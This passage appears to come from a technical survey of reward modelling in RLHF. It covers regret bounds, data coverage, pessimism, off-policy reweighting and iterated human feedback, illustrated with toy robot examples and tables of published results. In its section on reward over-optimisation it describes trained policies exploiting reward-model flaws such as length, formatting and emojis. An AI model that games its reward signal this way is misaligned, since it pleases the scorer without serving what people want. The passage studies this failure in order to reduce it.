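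In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between an accurate reward model and a good policy. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models and used different rules to choose which two to compare. They used the resulting data both to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model with DPO. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a reward-model benchmark and on the average of four tests of the fine-tuned model.

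| Pair chosen for comparison | Reward model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Most uncertain (InfoMax) | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Always the same weak and strong model (DeltaQwen) | +0.100 | +0.137 |
| Widest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.339 | +0.120 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.02 for the reward model and 0.008 for the fine-tuned model as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a reward model about as good as choosing random pairs did, but a clearly worse fine-tuned model. DeltaQwen produced the worst reward model in the table and the best fine-tuned model, though its advantage largely disappeared with two other training algorithms. DeltaUCB did well on both measures, so developers don't always have to choose between a good reward model and a good fine-tuned model.

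Melikidze and colleagues think wide gaps help because they make it clear which response is better. Such questions often have predictable answers, so a method that selects only for uncertainty tends to avoid them. Oh and colleagues also favoured wide gaps but saw no benefit, perhaps because all their candidate responses came from one model and differed less in quality.

However, the fine-tuned models in this experiment learned directly from the comparisons, without using the reward models. The results show that data can be good for one purpose and poor for the other, but they don't show how a policy trained on each reward model would have behaved.

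Other researchers still aim for overall accuracy. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a method for choosing comparisons to train a reward model, with a guarantee on the number of answers it needs. The method improved on existing ones in the reward model's accuracy and in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Training a new policy on the reward model's scores would be a harder test, because the policy could move away from the responses the language model already writes and towards ones that nobody had compared.

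## Why visited states and decision-relevant states differ

The states a policy visits are a reasonable first guess at where a reward model should be accurate, because a state that no policy reaches adds nothing to any policy's return. People often sum up the case for selective accuracy this way, and the QPA method follows the same shorthand by collecting feedback only on a policy's recent behaviour. But this guess includes some states that every policy visits even though they don't affect decisions, and it misses some that do affect decisions because no good policy visits them.

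The food-gathering robot's cherry is on both of its routes, so every policy visits it and its reward doesn't affect the choice.

Suppose the robot has to get back to its charger and there is a ravine in the way. Each ordinary square has a reward of −1, because the person wants the robot back soon. The path around the ravine has six ordinary squares, for a return of −6. The straight line has two, plus the cliff edge, where the robot falls and gets −100, for a return of −102. A good policy never goes near the edge, so a developer who wanted accuracy only where a good policy goes would ask nothing about it. If the reward model then scored the edge at −3, the straight line would appear to have a return of −5, and the robot would drive into the ravine.

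The edge's score doesn't have to be accurate, though, because any score below −4 keeps the robot on the safe path, whether it is −5 or −1,000,000.

### The two-policy regret bound

A short derivation covers both examples. Let B be the truly best policy and C the policy the system chooses. G is the true return and Ĝ is the return according to the learned rewards. The regret is G(B) − G(C). Adding and subtracting both learned returns gives

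regret = [G(B) − Ĝ(B)] + [Ĝ(B) − Ĝ(C)] + [Ĝ(C) − G(C)]

The system chose C because it had the highest learned return, so the middle bracket can't be positive. Dropping it leaves

regret ≤ [G(B) − Ĝ(B)] + [Ĝ(C) − G(C)]

Regret is therefore at most the underestimation along the best policy plus the overestimation along the chosen one. With known dynamics, each return is a sum of visitation frequencies times rewards, so the same bound is

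regret ≤ Σ (f_B(s) − f_C(s)) × (r(s) − r̂(s))

The first bracket is zero for the cherry, because both routes visit it equally often, and −1 for the cliff edge if the robot takes the straight line. Scoring the cliff edge −3 instead of −100 makes the second bracket −97, so the bound is 97. The true regret is 96. The difference of 1 is the middle bracket, the margin by which the straight line looked better than the safe path.

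In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) derive the same bound for language models trained with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty cancels because it appears in both the true and the learned objective.

Choosing questions is difficult because C depends on the answers. Before the robot has learned anything about the edge, neither its current policy nor the best policy goes there. The edge enters the bound only because a wrong score would send the next policy there. The shorthand is therefore correct about the policy that training produces, but a developer has to choose questions before knowing where that policy will go.

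### Why overestimates do more damage

For the system to choose some policy P over B, P's learned return has to be at least as high as B's. That requires

(overestimation of P) + (underestimation of B) ≥ G(B) − G(P)

The straight line's true return is 96 lower than the safe path's. If the reward model gets the safe path's return right, it can overestimate the straight line's return by 95, or underestimate it by any amount, without causing regret. So away from the best policy, rewards need only be accurate enough that no bad policy has a higher learned return than the best one.

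Even the best policy doesn't always need an accurate estimate. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves a related bound that holds for any decision based on an estimate. The first part of the bound is small if at least one good option has an estimate that isn't far too low. For example, if the estimate for the best policy is far too low, little is lost when the second-best policy is nearly as good and has an accurate estimate. The second part is the largest overestimation of any option, so a single bad policy with a very high estimate can make it large.

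Suppose one policy is worth 3 and the system knows this exactly. Another 1,000 policies are worth nothing, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each of these has about a 0.13% chance of being estimated above 3, but the chance that at least one is comes to about 74%. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks are like this, with far more bad policies than good ones and too little data to be sure about most of them. In some cases a system can have almost unlimited data from a near-optimal policy and still do badly, because that data gives little information about the others.

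Their remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty from each estimate in proportion to its uncertainty. In the example, subtracting three standard deviations makes it extremely unlikely that any worthless policy looks better than 3. Pessimism also lowers the estimate for a good policy that the system is unsure about. In the bound that Buckman and colleagues prove, full pessimism removes the term for the largest overestimation but doubles the term for uncertainty about good policies. They expect the best setting to lie between none and full.

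Pessimism requires an uncertainty estimate that is large where the system has learned nothing, and a single score for the cliff edge doesn't provide one.

### Which states are worth labelling

Chaudhari and colleagues tested which rewards a learner needs. They recorded data from a policy that followed an expert about half the time and otherwise acted at random, then removed all the rewards. They restored the rewards in states chosen by a selection rule and gave every other state a reward of either zero or the lowest possible value. A standard algorithm then learned a policy from this data.

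The table gives the average return with 30% of the states labelled. "Visited in the data" means the rule favours states in proportion to how often they appear in the recordings. "Visited by the current policy" means the system retrains its policy after each label and samples the next state to label from those the new policy visits. The last column is the best result that any selection of that size achieved, which the researchers found by exhaustive search.

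| Task | Visited in the data | Visited by the current policy | Uniform choice | Best selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 5.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 11.8 | 12.6 | 10.3 | 17.8 |
| Cliff | −463 | −93 | −1,275 | −84 |
| Two rooms | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| Two rooms with traps | −47 | −50 | −29 | 1.0 |

Choosing which states to label based on the policy's visits worked better than choosing uniformly in the first three tasks. In the cliff task, labelling where the current policy went was nearly as good as the best selection method. This is probably because the learner sees no penalty for an unlabelled piece of cliff, so the policy walks off it, and that piece is then likely to be labelled next. Visited states are a good stand-in for decision-relevant states here because the learner can safely make the mistake in a simulation.

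In the two-room task, the robot starts in one room of 25 squares and has to reach a goal in another through a single doorway. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. Uniform choice did better than both kinds of visit-based choice at every budget. Chaudhari and colleagues say this is because choosing by visits can overlook the doorway, which the data rarely includes but every successful path must cross. However, the doorway's reward is zero, the same as the default, so labelling it can't teach the learner anything. More likely, the doorway keeps much of the data in the first room, so choosing by visits uses labels there and takes a long time to label the goal.

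The results fit this explanation. Uniform choice gave average returns of 0.26, 0.53, 0.72, 0.91 and 0.99 as the labelled share rose from 10% to 90%. These are close to the chance that a random selection includes at least one of two particular squares, as would happen if the robot could enter the goal from two squares and a label on either one were enough.

Chaudhari and colleagues also looked for patterns in the best selections:

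- **States on the best paths.** In the graph task, where moves always work as intended, the best selection starts with the goal and then adds other states that keep the robot on a high-return path.
- **States near the best paths.** In the tree task, the robot goes the wrong way 15% of the time. The best selections include states it might slip into, so that it can find its way back.
- **States with penalties.** Traps and similar hazards get labels early, even on small budgets, so that later policies avoid them.

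A developer who labelled only the states a good policy visits would cover the best paths, and some nearby states if the recordings included slips. Penalized states would tend to go unlabelled because a good policy avoids them, as it does the cliff edge. But how urgently a hazard needs a label depends on what reward the learner assumes for unlabelled states. If it assumed the lowest possible reward, it would avoid an unlabelled trap.

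Even with a default of zero, the best selection in the trap task reached the maximum return with 10% of the states labelled, which is about five squares, fewer than the six traps. Once the learner has the correct reward of 1 for the goal, it doesn't choose a trap with an estimated reward of 0, although the true reward there is −100. This agrees with the bound, because a large overestimate does no harm as long as a better option has an accurate score.

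The default also causes problems in ordinary states. In the standard version of the cliff task, each step has a reward of −1, so an unlabelled square looks slightly better than a labelled one and the policy may stay there. Even the best selection had a return of only −66 when 70% of the states were labelled, but its return rose to −13 at 90%.

Exhaustive search is impractical for all but small problems, since there are over 10¹⁴ ways to choose 25 states out of 50. The researchers found that adding one state at a time, always the one that most improves the resulting policy, did nearly as well. But each trial requires training a new policy and measuring its true return. With human values, a developer would have to let a poorly informed policy act and then ask people how well it did.

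### Errors that are harmless or even helpful

The two-policy bound assumes that training finds the policy with the highest learned return. If it doesn't, Ĝ(B) − Ĝ(C) can be positive and has to stay in the bound. An error in the rewards can then help if it makes the best policy easier to find.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied this for policy gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models. These methods make an output more probable if it scores above the current average and less probable if it scores below. In the simplest version of their theory, the strength of the push is

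push on an output = its current probability × (its score − the current average score)

Suppose a model gives the best response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 90% of the time and bad ones 9% of the time, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 respectively. The average reward is 0.64. Training pushes on each response in proportion to its probability times its reward minus the average, which gives 0.0036 for the best response and 0.144 for the mediocre one, 40 times as much. Training therefore moves towards the mediocre response first and may stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the average drops to −0.98. The push is then about +0.02 on the best response and −0.018 on the mediocre one, so training moves towards the best response from the start.

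Shang and colleagues divide reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones:

| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: training can end at the bad output |
| A bad output scores above average but below the best one, and starts out more probable than it | Harmful: training can stall at the bad output |
| An output's wrong score is below the starting average | Usually benign, unless it is the best output: it attracts no probability |
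| An output with a wrong score is very improbable at the start | Benign: it has little influence on training |
| A mediocre output scores low, and starts out more probable than the best one | Beneficial: training doesn't stall there |

The third row resembles the asymmetry in the regret bound, since low scores for outputs other than the best one do little damage. The beneficial case has an exception when the model represents the mediocre and best responses similarly, because pushing one down also pushes the other down. Shang and colleagues show that training may then reach the best response only if the mediocre one gets a fair score.

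They found a practical example in tasks where a response has to satisfy two constraints, so giving half a point for each one overrates partly correct responses. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. When it initially met them about equally often, both schemes usually worked. In some other cases, half points succeeded and rewarding only full success failed, so the starting probabilities don't fully determine which scheme works.

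### How improbable is improbable enough?

The benign error at improbable outputs is the closest thing here to a proof of the shorthand. Shang and colleagues considered two training runs from the same starting model, one using the true rewards and the other using rewards that are wrong on some set of outputs. They proved that the two policies differ by at most ε up to training time T if

starting probability of the set ≤ 2ε / (Δ × exp(10B²T))

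Here Δ is the largest error in the set and B is the length of the longest vector the model uses to represent an output. The difference between the policies is their total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The condition applies to the combined probability of all the outputs with wrong scores, which matters for language models because nearly every individual response is improbable.

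The exponential makes the condition very strict. With B = 1, Δ = 2 (the maximum, since rewards run from −1 to 1) and ε = 1%, the set must start with a probability below about one in 2.2 million for T = 1, and one in 49 billion for T = 2. Yet very little happens in one unit of training time. In the example above, if the mediocre response has a reward of −1, the probability of the best response would rise only from 1% to about 1.04%.

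This is a worst-case guarantee, so training may tolerate much more in practice. But the guarantee doesn't support ignoring rare outputs throughout a long training run, because the proof relies on outputs that start rare staying rare for a while, and a high score makes an output more common over time. The theory also simplifies training to a single prompt, a linear model and exact gradients.

### Which accuracy measures predict results

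Developers usually judge reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of recorded comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response highest. Shang and colleagues tested whether adjusting ranking accuracy for harmless errors made it better at predicting how much a language model improves when trained with the reward model. They trained four language models with up to 3 billion parameters, using 13 different reward models for each, and measured improvement using another reward model as the ground truth.

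The first adjustment does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the inferior responses all score below the language model's average. This usually predicted the results better than ordinary ranking accuracy and led to better choices of reward model. The second adjustment gives more weight to comparisons between responses the language model is likely to write, but it did not help consistently.

That is an imperfect test of the shorthand, because the researchers averaged the probability over the length of each response to avoid penalising long ones, which makes the weights far more even than the real frequencies. Accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted results much better than accuracy on a general benchmark, so it seems to matter which situations a developer tests. However, none of the measures predicted results well. Their correlations with improvement stayed below 0.4, and some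 were negative.

### Coverage

A reward model can have a low average error on its training data and still be badly wrong about something the data rarely includes. Coverage describes how well the data represents the situations another policy would reach. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, define a coverage coefficient for language models. For each response, divide the new policy's probability of giving it by the data-collecting policy's probability. The coefficient is the average of this ratio over the responses that the new policy gives. It is 1 if the policies are the same and infinite if the new policy gives a response that the old one never does. A standard inequality connects it to the errors:

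average error under the new policy ≤ √(coverage coefficient × mean squared error in the data)

Suppose the data-collecting policy gives a certain response once in 1,000 times, and the reward model overrates that response by 10 but scores everything else correctly. The mean squared error in the data is 100 / 1,000 = 0.1, which looks small. But if the new policy always gives that response, the coefficient is 1,000 and the limit is √(1,000 × 0.1) = 10, which is the full error on that response.

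The regret bound contains errors along both the best policy and the chosen policy, so a guarantee of this kind needs data that covers both. Covering the best policy limits underestimation, and covering the chosen policy limits overestimation. Since nobody knows the chosen policy in advance, the data has to cover every policy that training might produce, unless something restricts the choice.

Song and colleagues compared how much data coverage two training methods need. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can fail unless the data covers every possible policy. In their example, the starting model gives only two of three possible responses. DPO can fit people's preferences between those two almost perfectly and still put probability on the third, because the data doesn't constrain it. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model needs coverage only of policies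 near that model. If the largest possible score is R and the penalty has strength β, the trained model's divergence from the starting model is at most 2R / β.

A model can stay close to the starting model in this sense and still make some responses far more likely. A response that the starting model gives about 4.5 times in a million can rise to 10% while the divergence stays below 1. That is about a 22,000-fold increase, and any error in the response's score counts for that much more. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that such probability ratios are reasonably small.

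Pessimism weakens the requirement further by lowering the scores of policies that the data doesn't cover. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) recounts how work on learning from fixed data has gradually moved from requiring coverage of all policies to requiring coverage of a single good one. For learning from comparisons, Song and colleagues note that the known method with this guarantee takes too much computation for language models. In *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) offer a practical method with a similar guarantee. It starts practice runs from partly written responses in the data and penalises drift, and they proved that the result is about as good as any policy the data covers. If the data doesn't cover the best policy, the guarantee doesn't limit how far the result can fall short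 of it.

Data collected with a good policy may not cover the best policy's responses. In an example similar to one from Huang and colleagues, a policy always gives a response worth 9.99 when another is worth 10. Its regret is only 0.01, but its coverage coefficient for the best policy is infinite. Huang and colleagues proved that a drift penalty rules out such extreme cases, because any policy close to optimal under the penalty keeps some probability on every response the starting model can give.

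Coverage is also a cautious standard because it includes every state a policy visits, whether or not that state's reward matters. Data without the cliff edge does not cover the straight line, but the robot is still safe as long as the edge has a low enough score. A developer who insisted on full coverage would also collect ratings of the cherry, even if its reward doesn't matter.

When a system learns from comparisons, the data may provide no information about a state's reward even if that state is visited often. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires two kinds of coverage. The data must include the relevant situations, so that the system can learn what actions lead to, and enough differences between the behaviours that people compare. If both clips in every comparison include the cherry, its reward remains unknown even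 though it appears throughout the data. This does no harm as long as both of the robot's routes also include the cherry, because the regret bound also depends on differences between behaviours.

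## What happens as training moves the policy

People can only compare responses that some policy has already produced, and training on those comparisons then changes the policy. At first a language model still writes the kinds of responses people compared, so the reward model scores them fairly accurately. As training continues, the language model writes more of whatever scores highly, including responses unlike any in the data. The average score keeps rising while the quality people would see levels off or falls, which is called reward over-optimisation. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, list response length, formatting and emojis among the features that policies exploit.

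Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the problem to poor coverage, meaning that the comparisons include too few of the responses that the trained model later gives. They explain that the resulting error is hard to bound because the same comparisons determine both the reward model's mistakes and the policy trained on that model, so training pushes the policy towards responses whose scores are too high.

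### Why more of the old data may not help

Suppose a language model gives short, medium or long answers, with true rewards of 3, 4 and 3. The reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount for each step up in length, so it can't represent a peak in the middle.

The original policy gives short answers 50% of the time, medium ones 40% and long ones 10%. Most of its informative comparisons are between short and medium answers, and people usually prefer the medium one. With unlimited comparisons, the best fit adds about 0.34 per step in length, so training makes the answers longer. Suppose the policy then gives short answers 10% of the time, medium ones 40% and long ones 50%. The best fit to comparisons from this new policy subtracts about 0.34 per step. Collecting more comparisons from the original policy would still give a fit of about +0.34.

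Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make this argument in general terms in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Fitting the reward model finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on the old policy's responses. If the model is misspecified, other parameters usually have a lower loss on the new policy's responses, and further training needs those instead. The two sets of parameters typically match only at the first training step, so standard RLHF may fail to find the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training.

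The argument depends on the reward model being misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the peak. With unlimited comparisons, a model that could represent the peak would learn the right scores for all three lengths, and the same fit would be best for both policies. Real reward models are flexible but have limited data, so their errors on long answers may come more from a shortage of long answers in the data than from the form of the model.

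### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues correct the fit with importance weighting, a statistical technique that makes a sample from one distribution stand in for a sample from another. For a comparison of responses A and B to the same prompt,

weight = (π_new(A) / π_old(A)) × (π_new(B) / π_old(B))

Here π(A) is the probability that a policy gives response A. The person's preference between A and B does not depend on which policy produced them, so it cancels out.

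In the example, the new policy gives short answers a fifth as often as the old one, medium answers equally often and long answers five times as often. Comparisons between short and medium answers therefore get a weight of 0.2, those between medium and long answers get 5, and those between short and long answers stay at 1. Refitting with these weights gives −0.34, the best fit for the new policy, and requires no new judgments from people.

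The full method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, works as follows:

1. Collect comparisons of the original policy's responses and fit a reward model to them.
2. Train the policy on the reward model for a while, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point.
3. Calculate how probable each response in the old comparisons is under the new policy, and use this to weight the comparisons.
4. Refit the reward model to the weighted comparisons.
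5. Make the current policy the new reference point for the drift penalty, and return to step 2.

Ideally the developer would refit after every policy update, but that would take far too much computing. Ackermann and colleagues refit after every 100,000 training samples. Two refits raised the total training time for a small model from 549 minutes to 653.

The old comparisons become less informative as the policy moves further. In the example, only about 138 of 1,000 comparisons between answers of different lengths are between medium and long answers, but these carry 69% of the total weight. By a standard formula, the weighted set is equivalent to about 270 unweighted comparisons, so chance errors in a few comparisons affect the fit much more. If the new policy gives each of two responses 50 times as often as the old one did, the weight for comparing them is 2,500.

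Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight. The bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so if the largest weight is ten times as big, keeping the same bound takes about 100 times as many comparisons. Language models give every possible response some probability, so the weights are always defined. But if no comparison includes a long answer, the data has no long answers to weight more heavily.

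### What the experiments support

The clearest demonstration is a toy problem in which an action is a point on a square and the reward has many peaks. The reward model, a neural network with four hidden units, was accurate near the original policy, but the true reward began to fall as training moved the policy away. Refitting the model with full importance weights restored its accuracy near the new policy, and three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum.

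The researchers then tested summarisation and a chatbot task, using a large reward model in place of human raters to label over 278,000 pairs of responses and judge the results. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the reward model rated the trained model's response higher than the dataset's reference response. Pythia and Qwen are families of small open language models. "Standard RLHF" means reinforcement learning on a fixed reward model, while DPO uses no separate reward model.

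| Task and model | Before training | DPO | Standard RLHF | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
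| Chatbot, Qwen 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The gains are large for summaries and modest for the chatbot. Only the first row is an average over several runs. When the language model GPT-4.1 nano instead supplied the labels and judgments for summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% with standard RLHF to 70.4% with two refits. In a longer run, the improvement had nearly stopped by the fourth refit.

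It is less clear that the weights caused these gains. In the language-model experiments, full weights would have varied far too much for whole responses, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. This turns a weight of a million into 1.014 and a weight of a millionth into 0.986. Weights for whole responses can be much more extreme than these, but the correction is still mild. Powers up to 30 times as large did no better.

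Much of the gain also came from step 5. In a single-run comparison, standard RLHF had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the drift penalty's reference point without refitting the reward model raised it to 67.5%, and adding two refits raised it to 71.7%. The researchers did not report a test of refitting with equal weights, so some of the remaining gain may have come from replacing a reward model whose flaws the policy had already learned to exploit.

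Reweighting moves the region where the reward model is accurate instead of enlarging it. In the example, the refitted model correctly ranks medium answers above long ones, but it now ranks short answers above medium ones, which the original fit got right. If training continued long enough on the refitted scores, the policy would return to medium answers and then move on to short ones. A flexible reward model would lose less accuracy, especially with such mild weights, but the method gives no reason to expect it to stay accurate on behaviour the policy has moved away from.

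### Keeping the policy near the data

A penalty for leaving the original policy doesn't improve the reward model anywhere. It keeps the policy where the reward model is already fairly accurate. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal trained policy is

π(A) ∝ π_original(A) × exp(score of A / β)

With a penalty strength of β = 1, if response A scores 2 higher than response B, training multiplies A's frequency relative to B's by about 7.4. If the developer then moves the reference point to the new policy and trains again on the same scores, the ratio grows by the same factor again. Three rounds multiply it by about 400 in total, the same as a single round at a third of the penalty strength.

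Xiong and colleagues keep the original reference point because, they note, when it moves, each step is small but the reward estimates end up dominating the final policy. Moving it also makes the refits more important, since the penalty no longer protects against errors far from the original data. Ackermann and colleagues also tried just weakening the penalty in standard RLHF, which helped, but less than their full method.

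How weak the penalty should be depends on how errors in the scores affect the policy. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect, judging a reward model by the true reward of the policy it leads to. Overrating a response by 1 makes it 2.7 times as common as it should be, relative to other responses, when β = 1, and about 150 times when β = 0.2. An error that barely affects average accuracy on the original data can therefore greatly change the policy.

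They divide the shortfall in true reward into three parts:

- **Temperature.** The developer may train with a different β from the one that defines the target policy.
- **Truncation.** The analysis leaves out extreme inputs, which changes the result slightly.
- **Learning.** The reward model's errors change the policy. The bound on this part grows as β falls and as the fitting data cover the policies between the ideal one and the learned one less well.

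They advise choosing the β closest to the target among those that keep the bound on the learning error tolerable. They also consider concentrating the fit on high-reward inputs. If the developer has to identify these with an imperfect reward model, the bound gets worse, because the weights may concentrate on a narrow set of inputs that the model scores highly. Reweighting by the current policy carries a related risk, since that policy also came from an imperfect reward model. The proofs cover a simple setting in which the true reward depends on a single hidden direction in the data, so the exact rates may not apply to language models.

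Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate the errors differently. They ask how far a trained policy's measured score can differ from its true score, with the drift penalty included in both. The error comes from testing too few prompts and responses, from the common practice of capping extreme values when calculating the penalty, and from reward shift. They limit the error from reward shift with the coverage inequality from the previous section, which multiplies the typical error on the training data by a coverage factor, the square root of the coverage coefficient. This factor is at most the product of one number for the change in prompts and another for the change in policy. For example, if the typical error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and new prompts contribute a factor of 2 and the new policy a factor of 4, the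 limit is 0.4. Testing the policy on a million more prompts would make the measured score more precise but would not lower this limit. More comparisons of the old kind can reduce the training error, at least until misspecification sets a floor, while comparisons closer to the new policy reduce the coverage factor.

### Asking people again

Of these remedies, only collecting new comparisons adds information about what people think of the new behaviour. Xiong and colleagues note that the teams behind Claude and Llama 2 typically repeated the whole process weekly, having people compare responses from the latest models.

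Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this procedure over four rounds. In each round, they gave the latest policy 1,000 instructions, and a large reward model standing in for human raters compared its responses. They then fitted a new, much smaller reward model and trained a 410-million-parameter policy on it. Over-optimisation generally decreased from round to round, but every variant of the procedure still showed some after the fourth. For most variants, the gains became small after the third round.

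Fitting each reward model to the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones or a mixed sample of the same size. Of these methods, this one comes closest to making the reward model accurate in general. The model becomes accurate on new behaviour while staying accurate on old behaviour, though only on behaviour that some policy has produced. The developers of Llama 2 did something similar, keeping 1.5 million older comparisons in the training data throughout.

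Pooling would not fix the reward model in the example. Equal numbers of comparisons from both policies would give a slope of zero, which is wrong about every step. The strong results from pooling suggest that Wolf and colleagues' reward models were flexible enough to fit several kinds of behaviour at once and mainly lacked data. In that case, discarding or downweighting old comparisons wastes information.

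### Adapting the reward model without asking

Some methods update the reward model continuously. Huang, Xia and colleagues propose one called R2M, whose reward model also takes as input the policy's internal activations, which change during training. After each step, R2M pairs the policy's highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt, treats the higher-scoring one as preferred, and updates a small part of the reward model on that pair. On a standard chatbot test, adding R2M to an existing training algorithm raised the win rate by 5.2–8.0%.

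However, no person makes these choices. If the reward model overrates long answers, a long answer wins the pair and the update reinforces the mistake. R2M tracks how the policy represents its responses, which may make better use of what the reward model has already learned, but it provides no information about what people think of a new kind of response. Fitting the reward model to the policy's current behaviour doesn't guarantee that it scores that behaviour accurately.

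Other ways of generating labels automatically have had mixed results. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that samples ten responses to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning and treats a response from the largest group as the preferred one. In summarisation with Pythia 1B, the method had a win rate of 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for standard RLHF. On the chatbot task, it did slightly better than standard RLHF when used with Pythia and worse when used with Qwen.

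*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains one model to write critiques of responses and a second model to score those critiques. At each step, the second model first learns from the current critiques of examples that have human feedback, then scores the critiques of examples that don't. Human feedback therefore keeps correcting the second model as the critiques change.

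Another option is to train a reward model on features that old and new situations share. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) train the model to predict people's preferences in one domain while making its internal representations of the two domains hard to tell apart. They prove that the error in the new domain is at most the error in the old one plus a term proportional to the distance between the two sets of data. When they applied a model trained on rated short arguments to long essays, their method raised the correlation with the true ratings from 0.52 to 0.58, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on rated essays.

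Hiding the difference between old and new behaviour could extend the accurate region when people want the same things in both domains, but it could do harm when people care about the difference itself. In the example, length distinguishes the two policies, so hiding the difference would also hide what determines the reward.

### How the policy and the reward model shape each other

When developers collect comparisons from each new policy, the reward model determines which behaviour people see next. This makes some errors much easier to correct than others.

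Suppose 5% of a language model's responses admit uncertainty. People like these responses, but by chance the first reward model scores them 2 points lower than the rest. Among 1,000 random pairs of responses, about 95 contain one response that admits uncertainty and one that doesn't. After training with β = 0.5, only about 0.1% of responses admit uncertainty, and about 2 pairs in 1,000 contain one of each. People now rarely see responses that admit uncertainty, so their answers can hardly correct the reward model's mistake.

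Suppose the reward model overrates the same kind of response by 2 instead. Training raises its share from 5% to about 74%, and about 380 in 1,000 pairs contain one response of this kind and one of another. If people can recognise the problem, they will correct the score in the next round. Repeated feedback is therefore good at finding overrated behaviour but often misses behaviour that is underrated. Training can settle on a policy whose responses are all scored accurately while a better policy remains underrated.

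Loss of variety makes this worse. Huang, Xia and colleagues observed that responses to the same prompt become more alike late in training, so the reward model gives them nearly identical scores. They add a term to the loss that spreads the scores apart, which gives the policy a stronger signal but doesn't bring back the missing responses. In Ackermann and colleagues' chatbot experiment, variety was slightly lower with two refits than with standard RLHF, with an average of 11.3 distinct meanings among 20 responses to a prompt, compared with 11.9.

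The starting point for each round matters for the same reason. Wolf and colleagues found that policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Restarting from the original policy each time was more robust, probably in part because it brought back behaviour that an earlier reward model had wrongly discouraged. However, restarting discards the previous round's progress.

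Xiong and colleagues propose a more deliberate remedy, in which each comparison pairs responses from two policies. The first policy gives the best responses it can according to the current reward model. The algorithm chooses the second to differ from the first in ways the data leave most uncertain. The second policy doesn't have to be good, because it is only there to produce informative comparisons. If the existing data are already varied enough, the original policy can serve as the second.

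This could recover the responses that admit uncertainty, if the measure of uncertainty reflects how few comparisons include them. But the algorithm limits how much the second policy can differ from the first, and the limit tightens as the uncertainty between them falls. It explores near the current policy, so the reward model may still be wrong about behaviour much further away.

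## When a learned reward is used to train a new policy

Human answers are expensive, so developers often want to reuse a finished reward model. They may use it to train a different policy, to train a policy for longer or with a better algorithm, or to train in a changed environment. While a policy and its reward model train together, people can correct the reward model as the policy changes. Those corrections stop once a developer freezes the reward model and reuses it, but the new policy can still reach situations that the old one never did.

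### The food robot after the wall comes down

In the earlier example with made-up values, the food-gathering robot asks only about the apple. Suppose it learns that the apple is worth 8 and takes the apple route. Someone then removes the wall in front of the pear, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 20. This opens a third route past the cherry and the pear.

A robot that kept its uncertainty about the pear expects 10 from the new route and 8 from the apple route, so if it doesn't ask, it fetches the pear. If it asks first, it fetches the pear when the answer is 20 and the apple when the answer is 0. That gives an average of 14, which is 4 more than it expects without asking.

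Another robot keeps only a single score for each food, and the fitting procedure happened to leave the pear's score at 12. That did no harm while the wall stood. Now the robot fetches the pear because 12 is higher than the apple's 8, and if the pear is worth 0, it loses 8 compared with the apple route. Its scores gave it no reason to ask. The table leaves out the cherry, which is on every route.

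| Robot | Return if the pear is worth 0 | Return if the pear is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its uncertainty and asks | 8 | 20 |
| Keeps its uncertainty but can't ask | 0 | 20 |
| Has an arbitrary score of 12 | 0 | 20 |
| Has an arbitrary score of 5 | 8 | 8 |

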